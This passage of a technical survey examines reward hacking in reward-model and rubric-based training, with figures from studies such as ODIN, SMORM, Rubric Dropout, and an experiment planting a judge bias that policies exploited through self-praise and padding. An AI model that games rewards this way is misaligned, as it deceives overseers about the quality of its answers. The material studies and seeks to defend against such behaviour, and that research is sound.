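| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 405 | 5.01 | 2.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If the policy generates the same answer every time, picking the best of 405 changes nothing and the true KL is zero, so in practice the formula gives an upper limit on the true KL.

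A developer can compute the whole curve from one batch of N answers. After sorting the answers by proxy score, the developer multiplies the gold score of the i-th lowest answer by C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This weight is the probability that the answer has the highest proxy score among n answers drawn at random from the batch. With four answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Adding the weighted gold scores gives the expected gold score for any n up to N.

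Gao and colleagues found that a different curve, d(α − β log d), fits the gold score in policy training. Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Policy training also moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same gain, so we can't use KL to judge which method hacks more. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. That plot doesn't help to compare two reward models, though, because their scores have different scales, so it is better to compare how high the gold score gets and how far it then falls.

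In these experiments, a KL penalty in policy training worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point, so leaving the penalty out gives a more revealing test.

### Several scores on one backbone

Attribute heads might reduce hacking because an exploit has to inflate more than one score. Suppose a trick raises the overall score by 3 points but lowers the mean attribute score by 1, while a real improvement raises both by 1.5. The trick gains more on the overall score alone, but when the two scores are averaged, the real improvement gains 1.5 points and the trick gains 1.

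Averaging also reduces random error, but only if the heads make different mistakes. Under Gao and colleagues' model of a proxy with normally distributed noise, the share of a high proxy score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If both variances are 1, the share is 50%. Averaging two heads with independent errors halves the error variance and raises the share to 67%, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the share rises only to 53%. Heads on one backbone probably share many errors, and when the backbone gives two answers the same feature vector, each head scores them equally.

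Attribute heads could also help even if their outputs aren't used in the reward. Learning to predict correctness may lead the backbone to encode it better, and the overall head can then use those features.

However, a policy can also exploit the attributes, because a point of verbosity is far easier to gain than a point of correctness. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that such an imbalance can ruin a policy even when every reward is accurate. The study trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with one reward for correctness and another for something easier, such as brevity. Qwen3-4B trained on the sum of the two rewards had a pass@4 score (the share of problems solved in at least one of four tries) of 0.220. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave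 only a final answer, which was 1 instead of 4.

Their theory explains why the total reward can favour guessing. In one of their examples, a short guess always earns the brevity point and is correct 10% of the time, so its average reward is 1.10. A worked solution is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, so its average is 1.01. Training therefore ends with guesses, even if the policy starts by writing nine times as many worked solutions.

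In this example, lowering the weight on brevity below 0.9 is enough to make a worked solution score higher than a guess. But if the problem is so hard that a worked solution is correct only 28% of the time, the guess scores higher at any weight above 0.2. This fits the finding that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

Li and colleagues instead give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. This raised Qwen3-4B's score to 0.581, with answers 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. A combined reward model could similarly count style attributes only when the correctness score clears a threshold. But a learned correctness head is easier to fool than an exact check, so this gate would need its own proxy-gold test.

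A second reward can also reduce reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes image models that learned to include the requested objects at the expense of everything else in the picture. Adding a learned human-preference reward delayed the hacking and made it milder, but the hacking could still dominate with long enough training.

### ODIN's length head

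If a policy is likely to exploit length, one option is to give length its own head and then throw that head away. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a quality head and a length head on one backbone. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores, so together they have to explain the annotators' choices. Another loss term pushes length into the right head:

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

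This loss term is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score tracks length perfectly. Another term penalises overlap between the two heads' weights. Policy training then uses only the quality head's reward. The length labels need no human annotation, because a computer can count the tokens.

On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. That looks like a nearly complete cure, but the accuracy figures for two kinds of pair suggest otherwise:

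| Reward | Annotators preferred the longer answer | Annotators preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 86.8 | 39.3 |
| ODIN's quality head | 82.4 | 45.4 |

Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. These accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model did so in about 78% of pairs and ODIN's quality head in about 73%, so the quality head still favours length more than the annotators did. A likely reason is that the loss measures correlation across a whole batch of prompts. A head can favour longer answers to each prompt and offset this in the batch-wide correlation by giving lower scores to every answer on prompts that need long answers. Measuring the correlation within each prompt would prevent this, but requires several answers per prompt.

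The policies still improved. Chen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with many settings and compared them at equal answer lengths, with GPT-4 as judge. ODIN's policies did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model whenever answers averaged at least 210 tokens, which is slightly shorter than the average before training. Eight students also compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, and at all three they preferred ODIN's policies to ones trained with a length penalty. This human check is small but valuable, because few studies of reward hacking include one.

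Correcting for length doesn't prevent other kinds of hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in DPO. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting policy, but quality still fell with further optimisation, perhaps by more than it did without the correction.

### SMORM under optimisation

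Zhang and colleagues ran the proxy-gold test on SMORM, their jointly trained model. The policy was Gemma 2B in every run, and the reward models used either Gemma 2B or Mistral 7B as the backbone. The gold model was a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues trained the proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback for the in-distribution test and 80,000 from Skywork80K for the out-of-distribution test. The ratings came from HelpSteer2 in both tests. They ran best-of-n sampling on 1,000 held-out prompts, with n up to 405. For policy training, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method, with no KL penalty.

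The table lists the gold scores with Gemma as the backbone. GRM is the earlier method that adds a text-generation loss to the comparison loss.

| Reward model | PPO, out of distribution | Best-of-n, out of distribution | PPO, in distribution | Best-of-n, in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | Low | Above the separate models | Rises slowly, then falls | Falls |
| GRM | Rises | Falls | Rises fast, then falls | Rises slowly, then levels off |
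| ODIN | Falls | Rises a little | – | – |
| Separate overall and attribute models, averaged | Rises steadily | Below comparisons only | – | – |
| SMORM, overall head | Rises, among the highest | Rises, among the highest | Rises steadily | Rises steadily |
| SMORM, average of both | Rises, among the highest | Rises, among the highest | Rises steadily | Rises steadily |

Only SMORM did well in all four tests. With Mistral as the backbone, neither GRM nor the comparisons-only model showed clear hacking out of distribution, but SMORM still reached higher gold scores.

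In the out-of-distribution test with Gemma, Zhang and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers that also appeared in the comparisons, so the joint model was trained on no additional answers. Its advantage in this test must therefore come from the ratings or from training on them with an extra loss. SMORM's benchmark results mostly lack this control.

### Why separate models failed at best-of-n

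The result for separately trained models casts some doubt on the idea that more scores mean more protection. Averaging an overall model with an attribute model beat both GRM and ODIN in PPO, but did worse than the overall model alone in best-of-n.

Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, which was trained on few ratings and lowered the average. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) similarly suggests, for image models, that weaker reward models are more prone to hacking, though its method was among those that failed in Li and colleagues' tests.

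A weak model alone doesn't explain why the same average worked in PPO. Best-of-n and PPO may be sensitive to different errors. Best-of-n picks one answer per prompt, so a random scoring error directly changes which answer wins. PPO updates the policy on thousands of answers, so random errors partly cancel and the policy is affected mainly by consistent ones. If so, an attribute model that is noisy but has different biases from the overall model would help PPO and hurt best-of-n. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the difference in results is a good reason to run both kinds of optimisation before trusting a combined reward.

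### One head did as well as the average

SMORM's overall head alone gave about the same gold scores as the average of both heads. A policy trained on the overall head has only one score to exploit, so if joint training protects against reward hacking, the protection must come from better features. The result also means that the developer can train the reward model with the attribute heads and leave them out of the reward.

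But the two rewards may have been nearly the same, because the overall score can dominate a plain average. A fairer test would give both scores the same spread on the starting policy's answers before averaging them. It should also include the attribute heads alone, which these experiments left out.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how training changed the policies' answers. Training with the comparisons-only reward model raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while training with SMORM's overall head raised all five. However, these scores came from SMORM's own attribute heads, which share a backbone with the overall head. If the overall head overrates some kind of answer, the attribute heads may well overrate it too. Verbosity also rose with both reward models, so longer answers could account for some of the improvement.

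### How far to trust these curves

The gold model is the weakest part of the evidence. It is also a reward model trained on preferences, and in the in-distribution test its training data came from the same collection as the proxy's. Any bias in those comparisons, such as one toward longer responses, can raise both scores, and the test would then miss the hacking. Gao and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own setup, which can't detect a gap between the gold labels and what people want.

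GPT-4o provided a partly independent check. On 500 prompts, it preferred the policy trained with SMORM to the one trained on comparisons alone 75.7% of the time with the smaller datasets and 71.3% with the larger ones. Against GRM, the figures were 69.5% and 65.7%. These margins are too large to be sampling error. But GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail, which favours long answers, and no people judged the results. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how much the curves vary between repeated training runs.

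A curve that is still rising at n = 405 may also peak later. Under Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, it shows only that any peak lies beyond a distance of 2.24. They tested up to 60,000 answers per prompt, a distance of 3.16.

The small policy is less of a concern, at least for ordinary hacking. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. They also cautioned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Today's models are far more capable, and no one seems to have repeated the SMORM test with a large one. Li and colleagues used models of up to 30 billion parameters, but they combined separate rewards, such as exact checks on mathematics answers, and didn't test heads trained together on preferences and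 ratings.

A bigger reward model isn't a reliable defence against reward hacking. In *HARVE*, a 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on most types of hacked answer.

### Ties between good answers

Absolute labels can also limit reward hacking by identifying outputs that should score equally. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used them this way for generated videos, which annotators marked as a pass or a fail on qualities such as physical plausibility. The researchers turned these labels into comparisons in which every pass beats every fail and any two passes tie. They expected the ties to help because the ordinary comparison loss doesn't limit score gaps between good videos. The reward model can therefore give one good video a very high score for a superficial feature, and a policy will then learn to produce that feature.

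For a tie, with Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

−0.5 × log σ(Δ) − 0.5 × log σ(−Δ)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. If two passing videos score 3 and 1, the loss is 1.13, and its gradient of 0.38 pulls the scores together.

Lian and colleagues left out ties between failing videos, because two bad videos can be bad to very different degrees. Many of their comparisons also pair videos from different prompts, which makes scores comparable across prompts, unlike ordinary comparisons.

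The table shows how training with each reward affected a video model. Human fidelity and motion quality are scores from outside evaluators, and higher is better.

| Reward model's loss | Accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without ties | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Comparisons with ties | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Comparisons with ties, plus pass/fail classification | 78.3 | 0.883 | 0.115 |

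Including ties barely changed accuracy but clearly improved the trained model. Adding a yes/no classification loss to the same output undid much of the gain, so applying both losses to one score can be risky. *Safe RLHF* had better results with a similar mixture, so the outcome may depend on the data or on the balance between the losses.

Lian and colleagues attribute the harm to classification shrinking the average gap between passes and fails from 3.72 to 2.97, but the smaller gap can't fully explain it. Their training method divides each score's difference from its group's average by the spread of the group's scores, so shrinking every gap by 20% would not affect training. Classification must have changed the order of the scores or their relative spacing.

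The evidence for less hacking is also indirect, because it consists of final scores rather than proxy and gold curves. Training directly on the motion-quality evaluator raised motion quality to only 0.161, well below the 0.330 reached with SoliReward's model, which is hard to explain. Ineffective training, rather than hacking, may have limited some of these runs.

### A fairer comparison

None of these experiments shows that a developer should spend money on attribute labels, because more comparisons might reduce hacking just as well. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make this plausible in *RRM*. They started with 700,000 comparisons and built more by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. In the new comparisons, an answer written for the prompt is labeled better than one that wasn't, and two answers written for other prompts are labeled a tie. Long or heavily formatted answers often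 lose these comparisons, so length and formatting no longer predict the winner.

Trained on 2.4 million filtered examples without attribute labels, their 9-billion-parameter reward model was much harder to exploit. The answer it scored highest out of 64 beat GPT-4's 62.8% of the time after adjusting for length, up from 40.5% with the original reward model. The average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. In a separate test with DPO policies, the new reward model also did better than ODIN's, 52.5% to 48.3%.

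A decisive experiment would therefore train at least four reward models with the same backbone:

| Reward model | Training labels |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 40,000 comparisons |
| Control | The same 40,000, plus 10,000 comparisons of new pairs |
| Joint | The same 40,000, plus attribute ratings of both answers in those 10,000 new pairs |
| Shuffled | As in the joint model, but with the ratings randomly reassigned among the answers |

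The control and the joint model are trained on the same answers, so any difference between them comes from the kind of label. Rating two answers on five attributes takes ten judgements, while comparing them takes one, so a developer on a fixed budget should also train a control with the extra comparisons that the money spent on ratings could have bought. The model trained on shuffled ratings tests whether adding a regression loss helps regardless of what the ratings measure.

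All four models should first be tested with only the overall head as the reward, to isolate the effect on the features. The joint model can then be tested twice more with its attribute scores added on an equal scale, once with verbosity and once without.

The policy should have at least 8 billion parameters, and the reward models should start from the same checkpoint as the policy, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch alone can spoil policy training. Each reward model needs about five training runs with different random seeds, then tests using both best-of-n sampling and policy training without a KL penalty. Two gold models from different developers, neither trained on the proxies' data, would make shared biases less likely. People should also compare final answers of similar length. About 800 judgements give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%.

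A simpler test needs no gold model. Liu and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in their training data, then checked how often best-of-n picked answers with that opening. It picked them less often with their augmented reward model than with the ordinary one. A developer could add the same phrase to preferred answers in the comparisons but not to the rated answers. If best-of-n then picks answers with the phrase less often with the joint model than with the control, the ratings are reducing the effect of a bias in the comparisons.

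If the joint model's gold score peaks higher or falls less than the control's, the attribute labels are worth buying for robustness. If the two models do equally well, a developer who needs only a ranking is better off buying comparisons.

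## Using criteria written for each prompt

Attributes such as correctness and verbosity apply to almost any answer, so rating them doesn't show whether an answer about anaemia in pregnancy explains why the blood becomes diluted. A rubric written for that prompt can include this explanation as a criterion. Many developers now train policies on a verifier's weighted rubric score alone, without an overall preference score.

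The formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use gives positive weights to things an answer should contain and negative weights to things it should avoid:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) / sum of all absolute weights

Suppose a pregnant user asks why a blood test showed slightly low haemoglobin and gets this answer: "A small fall is normal in pregnancy. The liquid part of your blood increases more than the red cells, which dilutes them. Ask your midwife whether you need treatment, especially if you feel tired or breathless."

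| Criterion | Weight | True of the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma increases more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises the user to consult a health professional | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends high-dose iron without further tests | −4 | No | 4 |

The reward is 12/14, or 0.86. Recommending high-dose iron would lower it to 0.57. A blank answer would score 0.29 because it avoids bad advice.

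HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by the total positive weight only. The same three answers would score 0.80, 0.40 and 0. The two formulas always rank answers to one prompt in the same order, because each is an increasing linear function of the other. They can rank answers to different prompts differently, because rubrics differ in how much negative weight they contain.

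When each prompt has its own rubric, absolute scores may not be comparable across prompts. An answer that scores 0.86 on a lenient rubric may be worse than one that scores 0.60 on a strict rubric. Most of the experiments below avoid this problem by using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency between rubrics, but it also removes any information about whether the whole group was good or bad.

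### Learning criteria from comparisons

Expert rubrics are expensive, while preference datasets are plentiful, so several recent methods extract criteria from comparisons. The cheapest approach is to have a judge write its own rubric before choosing between two answers. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found this unreliable. They tested two 8-billion-parameter judges on 300 pairs from the hard split of RM-Bench:

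| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu 3 | Judge based on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random choice of the model's own rubrics | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated good by GPT-5 | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rated poor by GPT-5 | 39.6 | 49.3 |

Poor rubrics hurt about as much as good ones helped. But the table probably overstates how much a better rubric writer could add. GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the ratings used information about the right answer.

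C2 trains the rubric writer and the judge to deal with this. For each comparison in a preference dataset, an untrained model writes 16 rubrics. The same model then judges the pair with each rubric and without any, and the researchers calculate the margin:

margin = log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer)

A rubric is helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than without a rubric, and misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller. Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 is helpful, one that lowers it to 0.3 is misleading, and one that lowers it to 0.55 is neither. DPO trains the writer on pairs of helpful and misleading rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the judge to pick the preferred answer and recognise misleading rubrics. In use, the judge discards any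 rubric it classifies as misleading and compares the answers again without one.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues present Rubric-ARM, in which one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another, the judge, uses it to compare two answers. Both models are rewarded when the judge picks the answer that annotators preferred, and the rubrics themselves aren't labeled as good or bad. Updating both models at once would be unstable because each would be adapting to a model that was also changing, so Xu and colleagues alternate, training the judge first and then the rubric writer while the other is frozen. Training the writer first in each round lowered average accuracy from 74.8 to 72.4, but about 70% of that drop came from one of the ten tests.

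Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, derive criteria from the differences between the two answers. A 235-billion-parameter teacher model examines each answer on the qualities relevant to the prompt and quotes evidence for every judgement. It then writes a short list of criteria that explain why the preferred answer won. The researchers keep the list only if a judge using it picks the right answer, and they train an 8-billion-parameter model to write such lists, using 3,000 prompts. They aim for short lists because existing rubrics contain a lot of repetition. When they removed a few criteria at random from another dataset's rubrics and retrained a reward model, accuracy fell by at most 0.42 points.

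C2 and CDRRM show the rubric writer both answers, which makes the comparison easier but limits the uses of the criteria. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the rubric requires that the summary not stop mid-sentence, and the rejected answer does. Few people would write that criterion without having seen the answer, so the writer has already done much of the comparison that the judge is meant to do. Rubric-ARM's writer sees only the prompt, so the same rubric can apply to every answer the policy writes.

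All three judges ultimately name a winner rather than giving a reward based on weighted criteria. To train a policy with GRPO, Xu and colleagues compared each sampled answer with one reference answer from the same policy, in both orders, and gave the sampled answer half a point for each win.

### What the criteria add to preferences

C2 provides the cleanest comparison with training on preferences alone. Kawabata and Sugawara also trained a reasoning judge on the same 5,000 comparisons without rubrics, and C2's average accuracy on four benchmarks was higher by 3.3 points with Tulu 3 and 3.8 points with Qwen3. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens per judgement, but on RewardBench it still led by 2 to 3 points when the judge without rubrics was allowed as many tokens and decided by majority vote. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because adding rubrics to the comparisons nearly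 tripled the number of training examples.

Training on C2's choices also produced better policies. The researchers had each judge choose among sampled answers, trained policies on those choices with DPO, and measured the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Using C2 instead of the ordinary judge raised the win rate from 19.0% to 25.0% for Tulu 3 and from 38.2% to 40.9% for Qwen3.

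Rubric-ARM's advantage is harder to attribute to rubrics. DPO policies trained with it averaged 51.7 across AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another test with a language model as judge, compared with 47.9 with Skywork's comparison-based reward model and 43.2 with ArmoRM. But these reward models differ from Rubric-ARM in training data and base model, and Xu and colleagues took the older scores from earlier papers. They did not train a judge without rubrics on their own data. Rubric-ARM's 74.8 average is higher than the 70.1 of an earlier method that learned by imitation, but both methods use rubrics, so that gain reflects how the rubric model was trained and doesn't show whether rubrics are needed.

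CDRRM reports the largest gain. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4 on three benchmarks without a rubric, 79.0 with rubrics from a writer trained without the contrast step, and 85.8 with CDRRM's rubrics. The score without a rubric looks low. Liu and colleagues report 79.7 on RewardBench for Qwen3-8B without rubrics, while Kawabata and Sugawara report 89.1 for the same model before any training, only 1.3 points below CDRRM's 90.4. The prompts or reasoning settings probably differed. CDRRM's lead on RM-Bench is more robust, since it still beats Kawabata and Sugawara's figure by 6.0 points. The researchers did not train a policy with CDRRM.

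### A small judge for single criteria

To compute the weighted reward, developers need a verifier that labels each criterion separately. This takes a lot of compute in policy training, because every answer needs several judgements. Xie and colleagues reduced the compute needed by freezing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and training one linear classification head on GPT-4o's labels. The model takes the prompt, the answer and one criterion as input, and the head outputs the probability that the answer meets the criterion. Because the criterion is part of the input, one head can handle criteria that weren't in its training data, unlike an ordinary attribute head.

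NVIDIA had used similar labels in RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), published in 2025. It extracts yes/no principles, such as whether code is readable, from people's written comments on answers, and trains a reward model to decide whether an answer satisfies a given principle.

A small model's features seem to contain more information about the criteria than its written verdicts do. On science questions, the 1.7B model had a macro-F1 of 0.443 when it wrote yes or no, and 0.835 with the trained head. Accuracy fell to 0.741 on answers from two other model families, which matters because a policy's answers also change during training.

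Xie and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science rubrics with several verifiers:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's final rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B with trained head | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B with trained head | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B with trained head | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B with trained head | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

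The 1.7B verifier produced the best policy and needed 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the 8B model that wrote out its verdicts. Total training time fell by only about a fifth, because generating answers and updating the policy also take time. The two larger verifiers with trained heads were more accurate on fixed answers but led to worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these verifiers gave many answers nearly the same high reward, which left GRPO little to learn from. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and also scored the final policies, so any bias it has could raise both the labels and the scores. The experiment has no reward model trained only on preferences, so it doesn't show how rubric labels compare with pairwise preferences.

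### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A rubric only helps if the verifier applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a verifier wrongly gives credit during policy training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using rubrics written by language models. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

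Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the newly credited criteria, which the verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of wrong acceptances can rise with the weak verifier even if the policy isn't getting better at exploiting its errors. Suppose the verifier wrongly marks ten criteria as newly met at every check. If the policy also makes 15 real improvements, the share is 40%. If it later makes only five, the share is 67%, although the number of mistakes hasn't changed.

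Other measurements make hacking the more likely explanation. With the weak verifier, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters started at about the same 39% in medicine and also rose by about 25 points, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

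The results for the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, are less certain because the panel is not clearly better than it. Against medical experts' labels, the panel's unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of 80.5, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 of the disputed credits into three types:

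| Error | Share | Example using the anaemia answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Accepting two symptoms where the rubric asks for three |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | Accepting "a small fall is normal" as an explanation of dilution |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Accepting any mention of iron as correct advice on treatment |

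In the worked example, a verifier that accepted two symptoms instead of three would raise the reward from 0.86 to 1.00, and the policy would have no reason to name a third. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. The most common type, a third of the total, was accepting a response that met only one condition when the criterion required two. Splitting such criteria into separate items should therefore help with any verifier, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't try it.

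They also found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward.

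### Planting a known bias

Real verifiers have many biases at once, which makes it hard to identify the one a policy exploits. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced a known bias. They added 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for itself, or a particular format. They tested each feature with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on instruction-following and medical prompts, in eight runs total.

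The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers think the other two features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find in time. In medicine, training with the unaltered judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The policy found a feature sooner when good answers already tended to contain it. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, where 1 means that the feature is equally common in good and bad answers. The ratio was 1.02 for blessings in medical answers, where hacking began at step 68, and 0.57 for self-praise, where hacking began at step 460. There were only six runs, but the pattern held within both sets of prompts. It suggests that developers should first check verifiers for biases towards features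 that often accompany quality, such as length and clear structure.

### Dropping criteria at random

Another defence is to make shortcuts less reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with each other. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

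Dropout adds the most noise when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 4 weighted points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If dropout removes each criterion with 50% probability, both expected leads fall to 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The policy gets a steadier signal from answers that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a demonstrated mechanism.

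They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the gold judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policies on HealthBench's harder questions and on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600:

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
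|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

With one run per setting, the small differences in medicine could be noise, but the 8B policy's 7-point gain in science is more convincing. Dropout slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8B policy's gold score peaked at 67.5 without dropout and at 69.8 with 50% dropout, then fell by more than 16 points in both runs. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have improved the final score more than adding dropout and continuing to train. By the end of that run, every answer was hitting the length limit, so a length penalty might also have helped.

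Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three near-identical criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the gold score further in both fields at every model size. The gold score in medicine fell from 28.2 with the unchanged rubric to 27.0 when more weight was given to the criteria on which the answers in a group differed most.

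### A correct verifier and a worse answer

Neither a better verifier nor dropout can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. To see how much this matters, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The same three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

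The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics encouraged this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and under 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. No criterion had a negative weight. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

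Criteria that check for factual errors had 3.6% of the total weight. In an average rubric, an extra paragraph that gains 5% of the weight raises the score even if it contains a false claim and loses the full 3.6%. After that first false claim, additional ones don't lower the score further.

The 78.4% figure should be treated with some caution. The judges had no prompt-specific rubric, but they were instructed to rate five qualities and to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The latter instruction favours the starting model. A judge with different instructions might have penalised the trained policy less, and no people took part in this comparison. With the same trained policy, overall quality fell by 1.02 points on the medical test prompts but by 0.24 on HealthBench prompts.

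Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse overall. When Xie and colleagues had people compare answers to 100 questions, they preferred the rubric-trained science model to its starting model on 72. But that starting model had no instruction tuning, so it was much easier to improve on than the one Mahmoud and colleagues used.

### Keeping an overall comparison

These results are a reason to keep an overall preference score alongside the rubric, because a comparison can reflect flaws that no criterion mentions, such as padding or false claims. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the model for beating the starting model's answer would have discouraged the changes the rubric encouraged, at least with their rubric-free judges.

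An ordinary preference reward model might instead add to the pressure for length, since annotators often favour longer answers. Wang and colleagues' instruction-following runs also show that a comparison can miss hacking. The table sets their Arena-Hard scores beside those on IFBench, which measures whether answers follow instructions:

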